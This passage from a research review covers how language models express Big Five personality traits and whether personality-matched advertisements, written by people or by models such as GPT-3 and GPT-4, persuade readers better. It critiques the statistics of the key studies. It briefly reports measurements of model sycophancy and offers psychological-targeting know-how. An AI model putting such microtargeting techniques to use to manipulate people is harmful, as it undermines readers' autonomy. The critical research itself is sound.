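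Other critics accept that the scores change but doubt that behaviour changes with them. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the direction expected from people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A prompt describing an agreeable character strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often the models gave in to a user's opinion.

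One reply is that the Big Five are a poor basis for such a test, because broad traits seldom correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviours even in people. Several of the same researchers took up this point in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for the exact task ahead. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across three of the four tasks, compared with only 0.06 to 0.07 for the best Big Five traits. When the task was moved to a new conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while that for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The models' stated intentions on sycophancy had apparently influenced their behaviour only because those statements were still in the prompt.

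A text generator's writing is the behaviour that matters, and a model that plays cards cautiously can still write a reckless advertisement. Questionnaires don't reliably predict writing either. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work in which chatbots' self-reports diverged from the personality that users perceived, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the trained models they tested did better on a questionnaire than in open-ended text. A questionnaire can quickly show that a prompt has had no effect, but developers have to examine the text to find out what readers will notice.

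### Recognisable or exaggerated

Here are two invented replies to a party invitation:

> Count me in! Can I bring my sister? She's been dying to meet everyone.

> PARTY!!! I LIVE for parties! I'm bringing fifty people and a trumpet!

Both texts are recognisably extraverted, but only the first sounds like someone you might know. Most checks favour the second, because it is easier for a classifier to label and a judge who rates extraversion from 1 to 5 will give it a 5. A developer who keeps whichever prompt scores highest will therefore tend to end up with text like the second.

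Models seem to exaggerate personality traits. In the dialogues by Nagao and colleagues, the neurotic chat partner received the maximum neuroticism score in every style, so the scale could not distinguish a worrier from someone in constant panic. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questionnaires as real people with known profiles, and its answers were more internally consistent than those people's answers. Li and colleagues created BIG5-CHAT partly because they thought prompts describing a trait were unrealistic.

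A very high recognition rate is a warning that the text may show the trait more obviously than real people's writing usually does. Models would place only about 60 per cent of people on the correct side of the median for a trait from their social media posts, whereas judges placed 85 per cent of PERSONAGE's restaurant recommendations, which were only a few sentences long, in the intended half of the scale. This is not a failure on PERSONAGE's part, because the program was aiming for the extremes.

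CoMPosT, a 2023 method for detecting caricature, scores two properties separately. According to *Shachi* (2025), its individuation score tests whether a simulated person can be distinguished from the model's default, and its exaggeration score measures how far the simulation amplifies the features associated with that person and topic.

For the Big Five, a test could use real people as the standard. Researchers would recruit writers who score one standard deviation above or below the average for extraversion, and give them the same task as the model, with the model instructed to match those two levels. Judges would then rate all the texts without knowing where they came from. The share of generated texts that they place on the correct side would measure recognisability. Exaggeration would be

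exaggeration = (generated high − generated low) / (human high − human low)

where each term is an average rating. Suppose the human texts average 4.6 and 3.4 on a seven-point scale, and the generated ones 6.4 and 1.6. The ratio is 4.8/1.2, or 4, so the model expresses the difference four times as strongly as people do. At a ratio of 1 it would be lifelike. The subtraction also cancels any constant bonus that judges give to machine-written text, such as the higher ratings in the Mainz study. The developer could then soften the prompt, from "extremely talkative" to "a bit talkative" for instance, until the ratio came close to 1.

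The difference between human writers will often be small, so the test needs many writers to measure it precisely. It should also compare how much the texts vary within each group, because a model can get the average right by writing the same mildly extraverted message every time. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) notes that models often fail to reproduce the diversity of human answers.

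A message written for an extraverted reader needs a different standard, since its author doesn't have to sound extraverted. Researchers could compare it with messages experienced copywriters write for the same reader, and ask extraverts whether each one seems written for them or for a stereotype of extraverts.

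## Why matching might persuade, and the evidence from human-written messages

Extraverts may agree that an advertisement seems written for them and still not buy anything. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why matching a message to the reader's personality should make it more persuasive, but one of these reasons implies that matching will sometimes make it less persuasive.

### Why a match might help, or hurt

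The simplest explanation for why matching might persuade is that it makes a message more relevant. People ignore most advertisements, but one about something they care about is more likely to hold their attention. YouGov describes a study in which participants saw fictitious Facebook advertisements for a new product. For every trait except conscientiousness, participants avoided the advertisements less when they matched their personality, apparently because they seemed more relevant and less intrusive. However, people who don't avoid an advertisement may still not be persuaded by it.

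Matching a message to someone's personality may persuade them by appealing to their motives. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) traces this idea to theorists of the 1950s, who argued that attitudes serve a purpose for the people who hold them and that a persuader has to address that purpose. For example, someone who volunteers in order to make contacts will respond better to an appeal about networking, while an altruist will respond better to one about the benefits to society.

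A matched message could also be easier to read because its themes are familiar, and readers may mistake that ease for a sign that the product is good.

Finally, people may think harder about a message that seems to concern them, which helps the advertiser only if the arguments are good. For example, an introvert may barely notice the invented slogan "The party phone, now with sixteen ringtones". An extravert who reads it carefully because it is about parties will notice that sixteen ringtones are no reason to buy a phone, and may conclude that the company had nothing better to offer.

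The effect is easy to see with some invented numbers. Suppose that

change in opinion = share of arguments considered × their full effect + bonus for easy reading

Readers consider 80 per cent of the arguments in a matched message and 30 per cent of those in a mismatched one. Considering all the arguments adds 10 points if they are strong and subtracts 5 if they are weak. The matched message also gets 1 extra point.

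| | Mismatched message | Matched message |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 |
| Weak arguments | 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5 | 0.8 × (−5) + 1 = −3 |

With weak arguments, the matched message does twice as much damage as the mismatched one, despite its bonus. If matching worked only by making the message easier to read, the matched message would be more persuasive in both rows. An experiment with only strong arguments can't separate these explanations, because they all predict that matching will help. This risk matters in practice because tailoring can crowd out the arguments, as it did in the smartwatch advertisement that GPT-4 wrote for Xu and colleagues, aimed at readers high in openness.

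Matched messages appear to keep their advantage even when people are warned about the targeting. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested this with real British political advertisements from Facebook, which a language model had scored for their appeal to people high in openness. In a pilot study with 565 participants, a pop-up warning about targeting did not significantly reduce the advertisements' persuasiveness.

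### The test for matching

To show a matching effect, researchers need at least two kinds of reader and two messages. They then estimate

outcome = b0 + b1(trait) + b2(message) + b3(trait × message)

Let the trait be 1 for extraverts and 0 for introverts, and the message 1 for an extraverted advertisement and 0 for an introverted one. Here are some invented average ratings on a seven-point scale:

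| Readers | Introverted advertisement | Extraverted advertisement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Extraverts | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The starting point, b0, is the introverts' rating of the introverted advertisement, 4.0. Extraverts rate both advertisements half a point higher than introverts do, so b1 is 0.5. The extraverted advertisement scores one point more than the other, so b2 is 1. The matching effect is the difference between the two differences:

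b3 = (5.5 − 4.5) − (5.0 − 4.0) = 0

Extraverts prefer the advertisement written for them by a full point, but introverts prefer it by just as much, perhaps because it is funnier. A researcher who tested only extraverts would miss this and might report that matching works.

Comparing all matched readers with all mismatched ones can also mislead. With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, both averages are 4.75, which correctly shows no matching effect. If three quarters of the readers are extraverts, the matched average rises to about 5.1 and the mismatched one falls to about 4.6, even though b3 is still zero.

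A positive b3 also doesn't always mean that an advertiser should tailor. If extraverts gave the extraverted advertisement 6.5 instead of 5.5, b3 would be 1, a real matching effect. But introverts would still like the extraverted advertisement better than the introverted one, so the advertiser should send the extraverted one to everybody.

If researchers keep the trait as a continuous score, b3 is the matching slope from the calculation of what inference error costs.

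### Five advertisements for one phone

Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012), in *Personalized Persuasion*, applied the idea of matching motives to all of the Big Five. They wrote five advertisements for one product, each aimed at a different trait, and asked 324 survey respondents to rate them. The product was a mobile phone, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*. People rated an advertisement more favourably the better it fitted their own traits.

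Using one product was a good choice because the advertisements didn't differ in what they were selling. But the ratings measure only perceived persuasiveness. Each trait had only one advertisement, so the result for extraversion depends on a single piece of copywriting. All five advertisements targeted a trait, so there was no generic one for comparison.

The evidence for matching is that agreeableness is more strongly associated with high ratings of the agreeable advertisement than with high ratings of the other four, which is the five-advertisement version of b3. A correlation between a trait and the rating of its own advertisement would not be enough, because agreeable people, for example, may rate all advertisements more kindly.

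Jankovič, Kolenik and Pejović (2022), in *Can Personalization Persuade?*, tried the same approach in a phone app that helps people reach their goals. They wrote reminders that emphasised rewards and social attention for extraverts, harmony for agreeable people, order and efficiency for conscientious people, threats for neurotic people, and creativity and intellectual stimulation for open people. They used a ten-item questionnaire to identify each user's most pronounced trait. The app then randomly assigned each task the user set either tailored or untailored reminders.

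Over two weeks, 27 volunteers in their twenties rated how much the reminders motivated them. The tailored reminders averaged 3.71 out of 5 and the untailored ones 3.66. The study is a weak test because it could easily have missed a useful benefit or a real harm (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7), and because extraversion was not any user's most pronounced trait. A benefit from tailoring is also harder to show against untailored reminders than against mismatched ones, because an untailored reminder doesn't necessarily suit anyone badly.

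### Three campaigns on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) measured what people did after seeing human-written advertisements. Facebook let advertisers target users by their Likes but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database of millions of users' Likes and questionnaire scores to find the Likes most typical of each end of a trait. For example, liking the science-fiction series "Stargate" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

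The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to introverted and extraverted women for seven days. The second advertised a crossword app to people high and low in openness for twelve days. Each audience received both kinds of advertisement. The last column of the table shows the number of purchases for the beauty retailer and installations for the app.

| Audience | Advertisement | People reached | Clicks | Purchases or installations | Per 100,000 reached |
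|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverted (matched) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extraverted | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | Extraverted (matched) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introverted | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Low openness | Low openness (matched) | 18,210 | 296 | 174 | 956 |
| Low openness | High openness | 8,926 | 112 | 37 | 415 |
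| High openness | High openness (matched) | 29,277 | 427 | 140 | 478 |
| High openness | Low openness | 27,763 | 295 | 149 | 537 |

In the beauty campaign, both audiences bought more after seeing the matched advertisement. Overall, women who saw a matched advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one. b3 was clearly positive (0.90 on the log-odds scale, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes). In absolute terms, the gain was about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached.

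Matched and mismatched advertisements had almost the same click rate, 0.33 per cent, so the whole difference in purchases arose after the click. Matched advertisements had 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks, compared with 3.0 for mismatched ones. This is puzzling, because if matching works by attracting attention, it should have raised the click rate. Perhaps the matched advertisements attracted fewer idle browsers and more serious buyers, but they may also have reached different women.

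In the crossword campaign, matching raised clicks by a factor of 1.38 and installations by a factor of 1.31. b3 was again positive (0.72), but nearly all of the effect came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often after seeing the matched advertisement than after the mismatched one, though this difference could be due to chance. The advertisement for low openness therefore had the higher installation rate in both audiences, and sending it to everyone would have worked at least as well as matching.

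The third campaign advertised a bubble-shooting game to a single audience, fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. The company's usual text began "Ready? FIRE!", while the tailored one read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The tailored text raised the click rate from 0.56 to 0.73 per cent and the installation rate from 0.32 to 0.37 per cent. Calculating b3 would also require results from an extraverted audience, which the campaign did not have. A supplementary analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that the tailored text's general appeal was not the only reason it did better, but the campaign is still the weakest of the three as evidence for matching.

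A single Like is a crude measure of personality, so the researchers regard their results as a conservative estimate of what targeting can achieve. But people who like "Stargate" and "Computers" differ from fans of the band Slightly Stoopid in more than their extraversion. The results held when the researchers controlled for age, and in the crossword campaign for gender too, but some of the apparent effect of matching personality could come from matching people's tastes.

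### Who saw which advertisement

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a more serious objection in 2018. Facebook's algorithm partly determines who sees which advertisement, so the extraverts who see one advertisement may differ from those who see the other. A laboratory experiment can avoid this problem by assigning advertisements at random.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain how this happens at Meta, Facebook's parent company, in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Whenever a user is about to see an advertisement, the system holds an auction that takes into account each advertiser's bid and a prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking or buying. Different wording can change that prediction and therefore who sees the advertisement.

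Suppose, to invent an example, that an extraverted audience contains keen shoppers, who make 30 purchases per 100,000 people whichever advertisement they see, and others, who make 5. If keen shoppers are 60 per cent of the people who see the extraverted advertisement but 40 per cent of those who see the introverted one, the purchase rates are

extraverted advertisement: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20

introverted advertisement: 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15

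The extraverted advertisement appears to sell a third more, although its wording has had no effect on anyone who read it.

In *Reply to Eckles et al* (2018), Matz and her co-authors agreed that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought it unlikely that this explained their own pattern of results. Their argument has some merit, because an algorithm that found better customers for only one of the advertisements would change b2 but not b3. To reproduce the results of the beauty campaign, it would have to find better customers for the extraverted advertisement among extraverts, and for the introverted advertisement among introverts. However, that is plausible for a system designed to find the people most likely to respond to each advertisement.

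Later research supports the critics on how common the problem is. Burtch and colleagues, who include Gordon and several Meta employees, examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, in which advertisers compare two or more versions of a campaign. They compared the versions' audiences on dozens of characteristics. In 22 per cent of these comparisons, the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared a group shown the campaign with a group kept from seeing it, only 0.16 per cent of the differences were that large.

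An experimenter can reduce the imbalance by giving every version identical settings, including a fixed place for the advertisement to appear. Few advertisers do this, and only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest criteria. Those three showed no sign of imbalance, nor did 17 more that the researchers found over a longer period. The crossword campaign ran on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's network of other apps, which may have given the algorithm more options for where to show each advertisement. The matched advertisement reached twice as many people low in openness as the mismatched one did.

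Pal and Susarla (2026) argue in *Algorithm or Creative?* that controlling for age and gender afterwards doesn't solve the problem. The advertisement helps determine who sees it, so adjusting for the audience can introduce a new bias even if the original assignment was random. They propose adding a third group that sees the ordinary advertisement while the algorithm receives the altered advertisement's data. Any difference between this group and the ordinary group must come from the algorithm.

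Pal and Susarla tried this on Meta with a phrase aimed at women. When hidden, the phrase raised women's share of the views by 2.07 percentage points. Making it visible lowered that share by 0.68 points, leaving a net increase of 1.39 points, which is all an ordinary two-group test would have shown. The experiment measured who saw the advertisement, not who responded to it, but the same design could separate a matched text's effect on readers from its effect on the algorithm.

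The 2017 campaigns are good evidence that using personality in a Facebook campaign can increase sales, but much weaker evidence that sales rose because the words fit the reader. That distinction may not matter to an advertiser, who gains sales either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what wording to generate.

### The 702 experiments

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues left the Facebook campaigns out of their meta-analysis because the campaigns' enormous size made them outliers and the very unequal groups indicated that people had not been randomly assigned. They pooled 5,251 results from 702 randomised studies with 206,482 participants in total. The studies matched messages to many kinds of motive, such as cultural values or a desire to avoid losses, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

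Matching had an average effect of r = 0.20 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22), where r is the correlation between receiving the matched message and being persuaded. This is equivalent to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the average reader of a matched message would be more persuaded than about 66 per cent of the people who read the comparison message. The researchers note that other forms of tailoring, such as matching to age or to beliefs about health risks, usually average an r below 0.10.

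Matching effects vary widely around the average. Most of the prediction intervals, which show where the result of a new study is likely to fall, stretch from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50. The researchers estimate that about one matching effect in ten is −0.20 or lower. A company that tailors its next advertisement could therefore see a large gain, no effect or a loss.

Some of this variation depends on what the matched message competed against.

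| Comparison message | Average advantage of the matched message (r) |
|---|---|
| Conflicts with the reader's motives | 0.30 |
| Doesn't fit, but may or may not conflict | 0.28 |
| Neutral towards the reader's motives | 0.19 |
| Generic, the same for everyone | 0.17 |
| Mixed, with something for each group | 0.17 |
| Matched to fewer characteristics | 0.16 |

An experiment that finds extraverts prefer an extraverted advertisement to an introverted one can't show whether the match helped or the mismatch hurt. The table suggests that both happen. But the studies it compares also differed in their topics, participants and messages, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.17 only roughly indicates how much a mismatch hurts.

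*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports two experiments with American adults. Politically mismatched messages, such as conservative appeals to liberals, reduced persuasion more than matched messages increased it. Personality mismatches may do less harm, because few introverts object to parties as strongly as liberals object to conservative values. If so, advertisements matched and mismatched to personality should also differ less in their effects.

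Publication bias could have inflated all these averages, since journals prefer positive results. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little sign of it overall. Effects were only slightly smaller in unpublished dissertations than in journal articles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of 152 checks for bias, 32 were significant, about four times as many as expected by chance if the checks were independent. But 18 of the 32 pointed to inflated effects and 14 to effects that were too small.

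The exception matters for b3 because a large share of results from the interaction test fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. This can happen when researchers try several analyses and report the one that reaches significance. Very few of the 702 studies had registered their plans in advance, which would have made this harder.

The average of 0.20 is also not an estimate for the Big Five. The meta-analysis includes personality among the characteristics that messages can match, but none of its breakdowns separates the five traits from the rest. It also excluded many designs that suit personality research, including studies in which each participant saw every version of the message and studies that kept the trait as a continuous score. It did not count ratings of the message itself, such as Hirsh and colleagues' main outcome, as persuasion.

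The figures closest to Big Five matching are 0.17 for matching to a characteristic of the person rather than the situation, and also 0.17 for characteristics that researchers measured directly, for instance with a questionnaire. This makes 0.17 a better starting guess for Big Five matching than 0.20, although it still mixes personality with cultural values, political views and other characteristics. It is also almost entirely a short-term figure. Of more than 5,000 results, only nine, from two studies, came from attitudes measured between one and six months after the message, and none came from attitudes measured later.

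## Experiments with personality-matched messages written by language models

With a language model, researchers can produce a message for each end of each trait in minutes, or even a new one for every participant, whereas copywriters need time for every version. Matz and colleagues used both approaches in their 2024 paper, which reports seven experiments, six of them involving the Big Five. They used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, models from 2022 and 2023. A current model would probably write better advertisements.

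### Two advertisements side by side

In three of the experiments, participants saw the advertisements for both ends of a trait together and marked which one they found more effective. In the notation of the interaction test, with extraversion as the trait, a participant's ratings of the two would be

introverted advertisement = b0 + b1(trait)

extraverted advertisement = b0 + b1(trait) + b2 + b3(trait)

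and the preference for the extraverted one is the difference between them:

preference = b2 + b3(trait)

b0 and b1 drop out, so it doesn't matter whether extraverts like advertisements more in general. The slope on the trait is b3, the matching effect, and b2 is a preference that everyone shares.

The table shows how many standard deviations the preference moved towards the high-trait advertisement for each one-standard-deviation increase in the trait. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

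| Product and model | Participants | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, GPT-3 | 120 | 0.36* | 0.29* | 0.40* | −0.17 |
| iPhone, GPT-3, repeated | 471 | 0.16* | 0.20* | 0.29* | 0.00 |
| Nike sneakers, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 192 | 0.19* | 0.08 | 0.19* | 0.00 |

Matching messages to personality worked every time for openness and extraversion, only for the phone for conscientiousness, and never for agreeableness. A slope of 0.29 is modest. Treated as a correlation, it means that someone in the more extraverted half of the sample has a 59 per cent chance of liking the extraverted advertisement more than the typical participant does.

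Side-by-side ratings also make it easy for participants to tell what the researchers changed. Someone who sees a loud advertisement next to a quiet one may choose the one that sounds like them rather than the one that would persuade them to buy the phone. Such ratings also can't separate the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tailored donation appeals to demographic groups, mismatched appeals did worse than generic ones in both experiments, but matched appeals did better than generic ones in only one.

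The repeat of the iPhone experiment used the same advertisements as the original, and two later experiments reused the one written for extraverts. Four of the six results for extraversion therefore depend partly on a single text. They are good evidence that extraverts like that text, but weaker evidence that GPT-3 could reliably write similar ones.

### Agreeableness and neuroticism

Matz and colleagues suggest that matching on agreeableness may have failed because agreeable people care about altruism and harmony, and none of the advertisements mentioned either. Their other suggestion, that agreeable people are easier to persuade whatever the message, is less convincing. That could hide a matching effect in some designs, but it is a poor explanation for side-by-side ratings, where a participant who is equally impressed by both advertisements marks the midpoint. The advertisement for people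 low in agreeableness may also have been too attractive, since the researchers had asked for one aimed at "competitive" people rather than quarrelsome ones.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested advertisements matched to neuroticism and openness with 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line advertisements for a fictional "Xphone", and the human-written lines came from an earlier study. Each participant rated one of four lines on five-point scales. The table shows how likely they said they were to buy the phone.

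| Advertisement | High scorers on its trait | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, GPT-3.5 | 4.14 | 3.69 |
| Openness, human | 4.33 | 3.68 |
| Neuroticism, GPT-3.5 | 3.77 | 4.15 |
| Neuroticism, human | 3.74 | 4.00 |

Open people gave both openness advertisements significantly higher scores than other people did. Neurotic people gave the neuroticism advertisements lower scores than others did, but the difference was not significant. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that these advertisements may provoke the worries they address, making neurotic readers more cautious.

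However, each row compares different people's ratings of the same advertisement, so it measures b1 and b3 together. Open people may be keener on new phones, and neurotic people less keen, whatever the advertisement says. Isolating the matching effect would also require open people's ratings of the neuroticism advertisements and neurotic people's ratings of the openness advertisements.

Participants then saw all four lines and chose a favourite. The two by GPT-3.5 received 51.1 per cent of the choices and the two by people 48.9 per cent. The results were less even within each trait. The human line for openness beat the model's by 31.8 to 26.2 per cent, while the model's line for neuroticism beat the human one by 24.9 to 17.0 per cent. Each trait had only one line from the model and one from a person, so different lines could have changed the result. The percentages include every participant,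 whatever their personality, so they measure general appeal and not the effect of matching.

### One advertisement at a time

In another experiment, Matz and colleagues showed 192 participants four iPhone advertisements one at a time, because people rarely see two opposite advertisements for the same phone side by side. Each advertisement was aimed at people high in a different trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness). Participants rated each advertisement and stated the most they would pay for the phone, up to $1,000.

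The researchers had no direct comparison, so they needed another way to remove b1. They predicted each person's price after the extraverted advertisement from the prices that the same person gave after the other three, then analysed the difference between the actual and predicted prices. An extravert who would pay more for an iPhone after any of the advertisements therefore didn't count as evidence for matching.

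Ratings again rose with the matching trait, by 0.24 standard deviations for openness and 0.35 for extraversion. Each standard deviation of extraversion added $33 to the price participants gave the phone after seeing the extraverted advertisement. The increase for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant. But participants priced the same phone four times, and some may have varied their answers because they thought the researchers expected it.

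A preregistered experiment with 320 people avoided that problem by showing each participant either the extraverted or the introverted iPhone advertisement. Participants never learned that there was another. The matching effect was 0.25 on ratings (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.47) and 0.04 on willingness to pay (−0.19 to 0.27). Extraverts offered more for the phone whichever advertisement they had read.

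This is the paper's cleanest test of matching, and it supports an effect on how convincing the advertisement seems, but not on what people would pay. The test could have missed a small effect on price, because people's incomes and existing phones differ so much that the prices are very noisy.

### Tailored and generic advertisements

In their last experiment, the closest to real use, Matz and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write new advertisements tailored to each participant's most unusual trait, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. For comparison, they used generic advertisements from prompts such as "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". All 297 participants rated both kinds in random order, so the researchers could compare the two kinds across participants, using only the first advertisements each person saw, or compare each person's ratings of both.

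| Advantage of the tailored advertisement | Rating (1 to 7) | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, first advertisement only | +0.43* | +$117* |
| Rome, both advertisements | +0.24* | +$58* |
| Sneakers, first advertisement only | +0.17 | +$5 |
| Sneakers, both advertisements | +0.11 | +$2 |

The tailored Rome advertisements did better in every comparison, while the differences for sneakers were too small to be significant. The $117 figure is very uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from about $5 to $230. Participants could name any price up to $2,000.

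Matz and colleagues point out that a trip offers more to personalise than a shoe, and that matching may matter more for expensive products. But they also changed the prompt, naming the trait for the Rome trip and using adjectives for the sneakers. A model may well write a better advertisement for someone described as "low in conscientiousness" than for someone described as careless.

No participant saw an advertisement written for a different personality, so this experiment can't show a matching effect in the strict sense. The tailored texts may simply have been better advertisements. In the examples Matz and colleagues print, the three tailored texts are about 95 to 120 words long and the generic one about 70. The tailored texts also mention more activities, such as dancing all night or getting lost in cobbled streets. Perhaps introverts would also have preferred some of them to the generic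 text. Sending each participant an advertisement tailored to someone else would have tested this.

In these examples, the model also followed instructions only roughly. The prompt included an instruction not to mention personality traits, but the advertisement for extraverts ends with an invitation to "experience the extraverted side of life".

### Twenty significant effects out of 33

Matz and colleagues report that 30 of the 33 effects they tested were in the expected direction and that 20 were statistically significant. About two would be significant by chance alone.

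Not all of the 33 concern the Big Five. The total includes messages matched to political ideology, to moral values such as loyalty, and to whether people focus on gains or on avoiding losses. Adding up the results that the paper gives for each experiment, with only the first advertisements from the last one, also produces 33 effects. Of these, 22 are for the Big Five. (This tally has 21 significant results, one more than the published count.)

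| Outcome, Big Five only | Effects tested | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the advertisement | 17 | 12 |
| Willingness to pay | 5 | 2 |

The count is convincing evidence that the results aren't pure chance, but it doesn't mean that matching works 61 per cent of the time. The researchers dropped agreeableness after it failed three times and concentrated on the traits that had worked, which raised the share of successes. Many effects also come from the same participants or the same advertisements. If the extraverted iPhone text happened to be unusually good at attracting extraverts, that text alone could have produced several of the 20 successes.

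### Political advertisements and very small slopes

Simchon and colleagues studied political advertisements in Britain and tested a single trait, openness. They began with ten real Facebook advertisements, which participants rated for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The key predictor was the distance between the participant's openness and the advertisement's, |z(person) − z(ad)|, where z is a standardized score. In two experiments with these human-written texts, ratings fell slightly as this distance grew, with slopes of −0.07 and −0.08.

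The researchers then gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, February 2023) a definition of openness and had them rewrite advertisements for people high and low in the trait. They scored the results with a program that estimates how much a text appeals to open readers. The two versions' scores differed by 0.07 standard deviations for GPT-3 and by 0.51 for ChatGPT. If these differences follow a bell curve, GPT-3's version for open people scored higher than the other version only 53 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT's did so 70 per cent of the time. A smaller check with human raters also supported the intended difference.

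Simchon and colleagues chose the ten pairs with the largest differences out of several hundred for each model. Each experiment had about 800 participants, who saw one randomly chosen version of each advertisement.

| Writer | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first experiment | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Human, second experiment | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| GPT-3 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
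| ChatGPT | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

The result for GPT-3 narrowly missed statistical significance. ChatGPT did better, but unlike GPT-3, it was instructed not to oversell and to make the text slightly more persuasive to the target group, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. Even with ChatGPT, a reader whose personality was two standard deviations from the one an advertisement targeted would rate it only 0.06 points lower than a perfectly matched reader.

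The confidence intervals are too narrow. Participants answered six questions about each of ten advertisements, and the analysis treated every answer as a separate observation. This is apparent from its 48,173 degrees of freedom, since 803 × 10 × 6 is 48,180. The model allowed for generous raters and popular advertisements (random intercepts), but not for the fact that someone who likes a particular advertisement will probably give it high marks on all six questions. If the six answers still correlate at ρ after those allowances, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

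√(1 + 5ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the t statistic for ChatGPT shrinks by a factor of 1.87, from 4.25 to 2.3, which is still significant. It would no longer be significant if ρ were above about 0.74.

The analysis also lacked random slopes, which would let the matching effect differ between people and between advertisements. With only ten pairs of advertisements, this omission could matter more than the repeated questions. Suppose the matching effect varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.06, as a hypothetical figure. The average effect would have a standard error of 0.06/√10, or 0.019, and the interval around −0.03 would run from about −0.07 to 0.01. ChatGPT's ten pairs may well have had a matching effect, but another ten might not.

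Simchon and colleagues argue that tiny effects add up. In a simulation of 100,000 people, eliminating the typical mismatch persuaded another 2,490 of them, and going from the worst possible match to the best persuaded another 11,405. They counted someone as persuaded if their rating passed 3, the middle of the scale. A person who moves from 2.99 to 3.01 therefore counts as persuaded, though their opinion of the advertisement has hardly changed and their vote is even less likely to have changed.

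The simulation also seems to reflect the human-written advertisements. If ratings centre on 3 with a standard deviation of one point, and the typical distance is about 1, a slope of 0.03 would move about 1,200 people in 100,000 past the midpoint, while the slopes of 0.07 and 0.08 would move about 3,000.

Choosing a better advertisement may matter much more than personalising one. Stafford replotted data from a microtargeting study in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and concluded that the differences between advertisements are typically far larger than the differences between personalised and non-personalised versions of the same advertisement.

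### Semantic anchoring

Xu and colleagues suspected that personality prompts make a model neglect the product. In their first experiment, GPT-4 (November 2023 version) wrote Chinese messages promoting smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high and low in openness and in conscientiousness, with one pair of messages for each of the four combinations of trait and topic. The 189 participants used side-by-side scales to compare the messages in each pair on persuasiveness, attitude change and willingness to act.

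Only one of the four combinations showed a matching effect. Conscientious people preferred the conscientious vaccine message more strongly than other people did, by 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations, depending on the question.

For the second experiment, with 219 new participants, the researchers added semantic anchoring. In every smartwatch prompt, they now told GPT-4 to mention health monitoring, phone calls and mobile payment. The version for open people describes paying at a café "with a flick of the wrist", while the one for traditional people describes effortless everyday shopping. This time nearly all of the matching effects were significant, at 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. The exception was the smartwatch advertisement for conscientious people, whose effect of 0.26 was not significant.

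A third experiment extended the method to photography workshops, collectible toys sold in sealed "blind boxes", a music festival, disaster relief and bottled water. It had 210 participants and tested six combinations of trait and topic, each with three outcomes. Matching effects were significant for 16 of the 18 outcomes. Disaster relief, the topic matched to agreeableness, had three outcomes, so at least one of the significant effects was for that trait. The model has an obvious way to address agreeable people when asking them to help strangers, but not when advertising an iPhone.

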